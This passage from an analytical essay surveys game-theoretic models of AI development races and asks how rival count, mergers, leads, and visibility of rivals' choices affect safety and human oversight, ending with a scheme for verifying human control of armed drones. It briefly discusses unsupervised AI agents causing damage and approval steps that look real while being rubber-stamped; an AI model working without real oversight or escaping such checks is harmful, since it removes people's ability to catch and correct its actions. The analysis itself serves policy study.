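The 7.5% is also inferred rather than measured, because the model assumes that three racing laboratories devote half of their computing power to research and then makes the contest strong enough to produce that share. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. If the risk is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5–10%, though these are for advanced AI in general, not a full-speed race. At 10%, a month's delay would remove only 0.63% of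 danger when laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. That is less than the 0.75% that discounting and the shared hazard together require, so the laboratories would race at least that hard without a contest. The case for blaming the prize is therefore strongest for people who already think the race is extremely dangerous.

The number of rivals also affects what one careful laboratory can achieve. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the others slow down too, from 50% to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. When there are only two laboratories and one slows down slightly, its rival always does the same. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a losing laboratory keeps, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. One laboratory's restraint is therefore more likely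 to spread in a small industry, which supports the hope that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues place in commitments, but mainly where there are few rivals.

### When more rivals make everyone more careful

A year before his joint paper, Mattias Polborn found that extra rivals reduce danger. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how much its AI may do independently, which makes this one of the few race models whose central choice is close to human oversight. The player that allows the most independence determines the chance of a disaster, as in a weakest-link game. If there is no disaster, each player's chance of winning is proportional to the independence it allows, raised to the power α. This exponent measures decisiveness. When it is high, a small lead is nearly certain to win. Losing without a disaster is worth 0, a disaster −1 and winning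 π.

A single developer would take no risk in this model, since it has nobody to beat. Two developers are the worst case. Suppose α = 3 and one firm gives its AI 10% more independence than everyone else does. Its odds against any one rival rise to 1.33 to 1. With one rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 57%, but with nine, only from 10% to 13%. The extra danger to the firm is the same in both cases because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die".

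If the chance of a disaster rises in proportion to independence, Polborn's formula for the risk in the best equilibrium with *N* players is:

1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ))

At the risk this formula gives, no player gains from a small change, but with many rivals a player can still gain from a large one. With ten players, α = 3 and π = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. A player that then nearly doubled its AI's independence would raise the risk to 4.9% and its own chance of winning from 10% to 43%. That is worthwhile even if the player fears disaster ten times as much as it values winning, so the ten players would not stay at 2.6%. The next table compares the formula's risk with the lowest risk at which no player gains from a change of any size.

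| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, no change pays | α = 30, formula | α = 30, no change pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

More players still reduce the risk, but when small leads are decisive, the reduction is much smaller than the formula suggests. In that case, going from two players to ten lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points instead of 21.

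The result needs three further conditions, and I doubt that an AI race would meet all of them.

First, the players must reach the best equilibrium, but everyone allowing maximum independence is always an equilibrium too. The large groups of students in Texas ended up at the worst equilibrium of their weakest-link game.

Second, the newcomer must not value winning more than the others do, because the player that values winning most alone determines how safe the best equilibrium is. With α = 3, adding a third firm identical to the first two lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%, but adding one that values winning five times as much raises it to 22%. The more firms there are, the more likely one of them is to value winning this much.

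Third, players must fear disaster at least as much as they value winning. Otherwise, adding a third rival increases the risk. Polborn considers this condition mild, since hardly anyone would accept an even chance of winning a prize or causing a catastrophe. That is true of people, but a company with limited liability may gain far more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

Among firms that maintain software for banks, a new firm's effect on oversight depends on the source of the danger. If the danger grows with the number of agents at work, splitting the same customers among more firms leaves each firm responsible for less of the danger, as in the table for laboratories. Firms will then drop more oversight as their number grows. But if a single unsupervised agent with access to the payment network could disable the network, a small firm endangers itself as much as a large one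 does, and Polborn's model fits better.

### Would merging rivals help?

The obvious policy inference is that governments should let AI companies merge, or even encourage them to. This is what four versions of the models imply for the chance of a disaster:

| Model | Three rivals | Two rivals | One developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 33% | 0% | 0% |
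| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known (*e* = 0.5, μ = 6) | 0.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Polborn (α = 3, π = 0.1) | 6.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | 75% | 53% | 6% |

A single developer is the best outcome in all four models, but they differ on whether going from three developers to two helps. That difference matters because getting down to one is probably not feasible. Even if all the American companies merged, they would still have Chinese rivals, and a race between two national champions is the worst case in Polborn's model.

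Most of these models also represent mergers poorly. When two teams merge in the precipice model, the new team draws one random capability, just as any other team does, so it gains nothing from having a larger staff. In the model of three laboratories, a merger would remove one laboratory along with all its computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues represent mergers more realistically, because their industry keeps the same total resources when it has fewer competitors. They find that consolidation can improve welfare, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

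Merged firms may also learn less. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. An early release wins customers and reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Competition can make both firms release too early. But if their systems are very similar and private tests are unreliable, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its mistakes, even though they would earn more in total by both releasing immediately. A merger would make the firms more cautious in the first case and less cautious in the second. Dropping human approval involves a similar choice. A bank's software supplier can wait to see what happens when a competitor stops requiring approval, or it can drop its own requirement and restore it if things go wrong.

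Even a monopolist with no reason to race may choose a level of risk that is wrong for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that the timing of its release matches society's interest only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If a disaster costs society 100 and the firm pays 20 of that, the first ratio is 4, so consumers would have to gain four times as much as the firm earns. If they gain less, the firm releases its system too readily. The race models leave this out because they count only the competitors' own gains and losses. They also leave out the higher prices and poorer service that customers might get from a monopoly, and the political power that a sole owner of the most capable AI would have.

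Concentration can also make a disaster larger. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks or hospitals rely on a few AI systems, one flaw can disrupt all of them at once. Suppose a merger of the two software firms halves the chance of a disaster but doubles the number of banks it affects. The expected damage stays the same, but no bank can turn to a supplier whose systems still work.

Rivals could stay separate if something else removed the reward for speed. In the model of three laboratories, a binding limit on research does this. Publishing every finding immediately and in full also does, because no laboratory can then get ahead and each one's research moves the whole industry closer to danger. In practice, laboratories would publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors could also read what they published.

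The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does neither. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement on four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits could make each company's systems safer, but the companies still gain as much by getting ahead of one another, so in the model the accord does not slow the race.

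## Is oversight lower in a close race or a lopsided one?

If the stronger competitor is certain to win, oversight is lower in a close race, because a smaller lead lets that competitor keep less oversight without falling behind. But if the weaker competitor still has a chance and is desperate not to lose, a lopsided race can be more dangerous. Most of the models below describe states or teams developing AI, and they assume that both sides know how far apart they are.

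### The leader spends its lead on safety

Suppose that every team in the precipice model knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the capability gap between the best two teams, and let the leader choose safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with probability *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth that much. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s* from the leader's win, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as:

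*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without losing the race, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Gap | Leader's safety, enmity 1 | Leader's safety, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader keeps 20% safety. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to 10%, but winning would then be worth 0.1, the same as losing. If the leader kept 30%, the runner-up would overtake, because winning with 20% would be worth 0.2 and losing only 0.15.

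A gap of 1 equals the performance a team gives up for full safety. For example, suppose full human approval adds ten days to a software project, and one firm is otherwise a day faster than its rival. The gap is then 0.1. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend one day on approvals, and at an enmity of 0.5 it can spend two.

The rule covers only the leader, though. If both teams choose at the same time, the runner-up's safety level must be exactly *s* − Δ, since otherwise the leader could add safety and still win. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up therefore takes no safety precautions, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.9. This is harmless in the model because the runner-up loses. If the runner-up's system could also cause a disaster, a bigger lead would make the leader safer but leave the runner-up unsafe, at least until the gap reached 1 and the runner-up could no longer win by skipping safety precautions.

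### A lead as time to pause

The view that a bigger lead is safer also appears in policy debates. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped Chinese developers from evading export controls and copying American models. It said such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but others make a similar case. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

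Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could stop before its follower caught up. The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research. It also closes a share *k* of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, so it learns less as it gets closer. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *kG*/*a*)/*k* months. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress initially comes from the leader. A follower with the same lag but as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

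If both countries race at full speed in this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader spends its 12 months on a pause for safety research, the chance falls to 29%. But a badly timed slowdown can increase the risk. Limiting the leader's monthly risk lowers the risk from its own systems from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in development, so the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

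These figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' systems, perhaps by building a defence. Gan also considers a case in which the follower goes on to complete its own system. Even a 24-month pause by both countries then leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under the first assumption. The time a country gains from a lead is therefore much less useful if it cannot use that time to make its rival's system safe as well.

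### When the laggard gambles

In the precipice model, the leader prevents the runner-up from winning by adjusting its own safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies races in which the runner-up may still win. Two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. In every round, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait.

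A more capable version is more likely to win, but a state runs a high risk of disaster if it deploys the most capable version it can build. The risk is lower if it deploys a simpler version that it understands better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, so *e* measures enmity on the same scale as before.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The leader can deploy the simple version at low risk, deploy an advanced version at high risk, or wait. The laggard can build only the simple version, and deploying it is high-risk. If the laggard waits, it may reach level 2, where it could deploy the same version at low risk.

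In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the high risk is 11% per attempt, the low risk is 1%, and a state has a 1% chance of moving up a level each round. Suppose also that an attempt with the simple version has a 3% chance of winning for the laggard and 13% for the leader. At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits expects a payoff of −0.88, because the leader will probably win. A disaster would be only 0.12 worse, and winning would be 0.88 better. If the laggard deploys, the chance of winning adds about 3% × 0.88 = 0.026 to its expected payoff and the risk of disaster subtracts about 11% × 0.12 = 0.013, so it deploys. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting is worth −0.52. The chance of winning then adds 0.016 and the risk of disaster subtracts 0.053, so the laggard waits. It switches to deploying at an enmity of about 0.79.

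| Enmity | Laggard's choice | Chance of disaster, one state behind | Chance of disaster, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | deploys | 40.7% | 6.8% |

A gap between the racers makes the race slightly safer or has no effect when enmity is low, but makes it about six times as dangerous when enmity is high. The risk between equals stays at 6.8% because both deploy the simple version, which they understand well enough to use at low risk. A laggard that catches up therefore becomes more careful.

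A very weak laggard is less dangerous. If its chance of winning falls from 3% to 1% per attempt, it waits even at an enmity of 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to about 8%. The most dangerous laggard could win soon, but only by taking a risk it would not need to take if it were level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that people chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

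Better safety technology can make disaster more likely in this model. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is behind. If the most capable version carries a 22% risk of disaster, both states wait, and if they draw level, they deploy only the simple version. If safety research cuts that risk to 16%, both immediately deploy the most capable version they can build, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to 17%. Something similar could happen with human oversight if an automated check made unsupervised agents just safe enough for firms to start using them. At higher enmity, states may already be deploying the risky version, and making it safer then reduces the danger.

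All these figures describe the safest equilibrium, so rivals who fail to coordinate could end up less safe. The main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. That makes the model more relevant to software firms, whose agents often do most of their damage to the firms' own clients.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader might also be able to persuade the laggard not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states do research that produces useful discoveries and may eventually produce "transformative AI", which gives the first state to get it a lasting advantage. The research also causes accidents that harm both states.

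Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the agreement, they race from then on.

The required gap depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a bargain. If they are worth more, the laggard may continue its research however far behind it is, and the bargain may work only if the gap is intermediate. In one example, it works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because its chance of winning is good enough. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader has too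 little to fear and prefers to keep its discoveries.

Higher stakes can make this bargain possible. In the example, the loser takes a penalty of 4 in every later round. If the penalty were only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it, because losing the race would not be bad enough to make the offer worthwhile.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries with it works. Without shared discoveries, the laggard falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the agreement.

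Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons, some of them close to being able to build them, objected to a first draft that offered little in return for agreeing not to build them. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have had the ability to develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. But security guarantees from allies also discouraged proliferation, and some research finds that countries that received civilian help became more likely to seek weapons. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to exchange technology for restraint, but it is weaker evidence that sharing technology prevents a race.

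### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each choose to pause superintelligence development instead of racing at 85% safety. In their model, someone still wins when both pause, so a pause is more like careful competition than a permanent halt.

As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. In the version where a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, a state prefers:

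- to pause alongside a rival that pauses if *C* ≥ 5.2*Wq* − 1
- to pause even if its rival races if *C* ≥ 19.7*Wq* − 1

The same formulas apply to both states, but *q* is low for the leader and high for the laggard. A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to hold back and the laggard less willing. The next table gives the lowest *C* at which each state pauses if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1).

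| Gap | Leader, rival pauses | Leader, rival races | Laggard, rival pauses | Laggard, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good (*C* = 2), a small lead is more dangerous than either a larger lead or no lead with trust. With no gap, the states are in an assurance game, and a mutual pause is stable if they trust each other. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too, and the chance of disaster is 15%. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The laggard then wins 38% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 6%.

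If a disaster is five times as bad as winning is good, the same small lead helps bring about a moratorium. With no gap, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. With a gap of 0.1 or 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, so neither state needs to trust the other.

A mutual pause serves both states' interests only if *C* exceeds the laggard's threshold, which is the higher of the two. At a gap of 0.1, that threshold falls from 2.8 to about 1.7 if a safe loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. A credible promise to share the benefits therefore helps, as in Tan's model. The threshold falls from 2.8 to 1.2 if the winner still takes everything but the outcome is more uncertain.

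In this model, equal rivals can agree to a pause more easily when the disaster would be only moderately bad, because a laggard has the stronger reason to refuse one. Gan's model gives a reason to prefer a lopsided race. If a state might secretly break an agreement, its rival has less time to respond when the two are close. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the model's main scenario.

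### Why the answers conflict

The models differ most in whether a laggard can win by taking a risk. In the precipice model with known capabilities, the laggard cannot do this in equilibrium, so a wider gap only gives the leader more room for safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model and in the moratorium model, luck partly determines the winner, and the laggard's recklessness can decide the race. The moratorium model has a single round and still produces a laggard that races alone, so the danger from the laggard does not depend on repeated choice.

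Repeated choice adds a reason to wait. A laggard may catch up and learn to use the technology safely, while a leader can trade discoveries or, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pause until its follower catches up. None of this is possible if each side chooses only once.

Enmity matters in every model, but the level at which a laggard becomes dangerous depends on how much it gains from a shortcut. In the moratorium model, enmity is one third when *W* = 1 and *C* = 2. That is enough to make the laggard race at a gap of 0.1, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard waits even at an enmity of 0.5, because an attempt has only a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster.

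The models also differ on whose system can cause the disaster. If only the winner's can, a leader that is sure to win makes the race safer by widening its lead. If the loser's can too, as with software firms' agents, the leader's extra oversight doesn't protect anyone from the laggard's agents. Limited liability adds to this danger. A competitor's larger lead may make a firm more reckless if the firm is close to bankruptcy and dropping human approval could win the contract that saves it.

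## Does it help if rivals can see what the others are doing?

It helps if rivals can see one another's choices, at least when the danger is neither very low nor very high. Seeing one another's capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. If a firm can see that its rival has dropped oversight, it can respond, and the rival may keep oversight to avoid that. If a firm can see only that its rival is slightly ahead, it learns that a small cut in oversight might win the race.

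### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues show that information about teams' capabilities can make the race in the precipice model more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that doesn't know its own capability expects to win half the time, which at μ = 2 is just enough for it to keep full safety. If it learns that its capability is only 0.5, it expects to win one race in four, so it has half as much to lose from extra danger and cuts its safety to 25%. Stronger teams then cut safety too, and even a team with a capability of 1.5 keeps only 75%.

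If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on how far ahead it is. The next table gives the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

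Public information helps the second pair a lot, because the leader learns that it can keep full safety and still win. It is very bad for the first pair. On average, public information is worse than private information because close races are common. The two capabilities are less than 1 apart in three out of four races, and in those races the leader keeps only 44% safety on average.

At lower enmity, public information can be safer than private information. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public, because a lead of 0.5 is then enough for the leader to keep full safety. But at μ = 6, private information is safer again, at 2% compared with 8%. A disaster with private information requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, while with public information the teams only need to be close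 in capability. Doubling μ makes it a quarter as likely that both teams are weak, but only halves the chance that they are close.

The case where teams know nothing, even about their own capability, is never worse than the other two, but it is hardly a realistic policy because a software firm knows how fast it delivers. The practical choice is between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

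### When luck plays a part

In the precipice model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the model but make winning partly a matter of luck. If the two states' scores (capability minus safety) are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability:

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time at *m* = 4 and 73% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the precipice model.

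The effect of luck is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable. If one lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, where *m* is decisiveness. Winning is worth η*s* more than losing, where *s* is the safety level and η is enmity. The extra danger lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, since it wins half the time. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 2/(η*m*), so halving decisiveness doubles safety, up to the maximum of 1. The next table gives the chance of disaster in the same model for unequal states with an enmity of 1.

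| Decisiveness | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 50% | 39% | 15% |
| *m* = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information becomes safer at *m* = 6. At both *m* = 4 and *m* = 10, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut safety. But closeness is much less dangerous when *m* is low, because neither state can gain much by cutting safety slightly. With private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble, and they respond less to a fall in decisiveness.

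"Highly decisive" may be misleading, though. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins only 65% of the time, although a lead of 0.5 wins 95%, so public information can do harm even in a race with a fair amount of luck. But the harm doesn't keep growing as luck matters less. At these settings, the precipice formulas, which leave no room for luck, give a 49% chance of disaster with either kind of information.

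Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast how long the work would take. It increased spending enormously and went on to test a bomb, although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same path, disclosing capabilities will do more good early in the race than near the end. But rivals are likely to become more interested in one another's progress as the end gets closer.

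Publishing how well the two software firms' agents perform would probably do more good than harm, as long as banks are slow to change suppliers.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues match the model to four cases, which differ in whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
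| **Public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Ignorance may explain why the race began, but it can't explain why the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

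The launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 spurred the United States to speed up its own programme, as the model predicts when the gap between rivals is small and public. The United States had been giving the programme low priority, but it launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and none provides a direct measure of safety. The model also takes rivals' information as given, but Khrushchev bluffed about Soviet capabilities and South Africa hid its weapons.

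### How late can a rival find out?

The models above are about capability. To study what happens when rivals can see each other's choices, we need a model in which they can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can race or keep pace with safety measures. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between when a firm develops a system internally and when it deploys it. The rival sees the system only once it is deployed, and profits and danger also depend only on deployed systems.

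Suppose both firms advance only as fast as safety does, and each will race forever once it sees the other go faster. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival notices after a time *L*. If safety advances at speed *g* and a racing firm at speed 1, the cheat has by then built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races at the same speed, so it never closes the gap.

To put numbers on this, let a firm's profit rise at a rate of 2 with its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Let the discount rate be 3 and let safety advance at half of top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, the hazard. Relative to a firm's initial profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. Cheating is worth 1/(2 + λ) if the rival notices at once and 1/(1.5 + λ) if it never does. For a lag in between, the value is a weighted average of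 the two, in which the first has weight e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*). Setting this average equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which cheating doesn't pay, which Fudenberg and Koh call *L*\*:

*L*\* = −ln(0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)) / (1.5 + λ)

| Hazard | Cheating, noticed at once | Cheating, never noticed | *L*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
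| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

Observability helps the firms sustain restraint only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, a firm gains by cheating even if its rival notices immediately. From 1 upwards, the firms can sustain restraint at any lag. At a hazard of 0.6, they can sustain it only if each learns of the other's step within 0.09 units of time. At 0.8, they can wait almost four times as long, because racing is more dangerous for the cheating firm too. Even between 0.5 and 1, observability doesn't guarantee restraint, since joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

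The length of 0.09 units in calendar time depends on the model's other rates. If a unit is a decade, the discount rate is 30% a year, the hazard is 6% a year, and *L*\* is about ten and a half months. If a unit is one year, all the rates are ten times as high and *L*\* is 32 days. At a hazard of 0.8 per unit, the lags are three and a half years and about four months, respectively. So the faster an industry changes, the sooner its firms need to find out what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, to track internal systems before deployment.

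A delay also matters in the repeated game between the two software firms. They could sustain oversight if δ, the chance that each round leads to another, was at least 2/5. If one firm drops oversight and the other finds out only after *n* rounds, δⁿ has to be at least 2/5 instead. With monthly rounds, the firms can tolerate a delay of up to 17 months if the chance of continuing is 95%, but only four months if it is 80%.

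In practice, the rival would notice something sooner, because its own payoff would fall from 10 to 3. But it wouldn't know whether it had lost customers to a firm that had dropped oversight or to one that had improved its product. A firm that retaliated after every loss of business would sometimes start a race against a rival that had done nothing wrong.

Fudenberg and Koh's version with a lag also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until the firm deploys it, but AI agents that work without supervision can do damage on their first day, long before any rival hears about them.

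### Restraint needs an audience

Being observed also matters to a firm that wants to show restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each sees the other's decision immediately, a firm that stops knows its rival will stop too, so the race ends by a definite point.

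Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, a firm that stops falls behind its rival for a long time, so in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is usually short, both firms stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Under some conditions on profits, the race overshoots by at most an amount proportional to the average delay.

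Faster detection can also make things worse. When firms also doubt whether their rival is rational enough to stop at all, somewhat faster detection can leave each firm with little to lose by waiting for the other to stop, which eliminates an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

A bank's supplier that keeps real human approval loses business to faster rivals, and it gets nothing in return unless others can tell that the approval is real. If they can, its rivals may do the same and its customers may pay more.

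### Can anyone see human oversight?

Rivals mostly see a firm's results, such as how fast it delivers, which depend on both its capability and its safety. In the precipice model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so a team with a capability of 1 and 50% safety scores 0.5, and so does a team with a capability of 0.6 and 10% safety. A rival who sees only the score can't tell how much of it comes from skill and how much from neglecting safety.

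Rivals also can't judge a firm's oversight from its procedures alone, because an approval step that staff take seriously looks the same from outside as one where they click "yes" every time. The testers who let most of Anthropic's dangerous commands through would have left a normal-looking record of approvals.

Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in the AI industry, because many armed drones could attack either under a person's control or by themselves. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider a treaty that bans weapons from choosing and attacking targets on their own but allows remote control. They write that converting a weapon between the two modes could be as simple as flipping a switch in software, and that proving no such switch exists is "virtually impossible". Armies would not let inspectors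 read their code. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if armies did, they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

A ban on all armed drones would be far easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

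### Checking after the fact

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose to check afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack. Their scheme works like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the recording and the time. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different code.
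3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires. The command has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors collect the codes, while the state keeps the recordings.
5. If inspectors later ask about an attack, the state hands over the recording, and they check that it still produces the same code.

The codes reveal nothing about tactics or technology, even if somebody steals them. Altmann suggests that inspectors check attacks at random or when they have doubts about one. If they ask for 1% of recordings, an army that makes 50 attacks without human control has a 39% chance of having to produce the recording of at least one of them, and an army that makes 300 has a 95% chance.

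The weak point is delay, because inspectors would wait until a recording no longer had military value. Altmann thinks this could take months, though probably not much more than a year. At a hazard of 0.6 in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a one-year delay is too long even on the slower of the two timescales.

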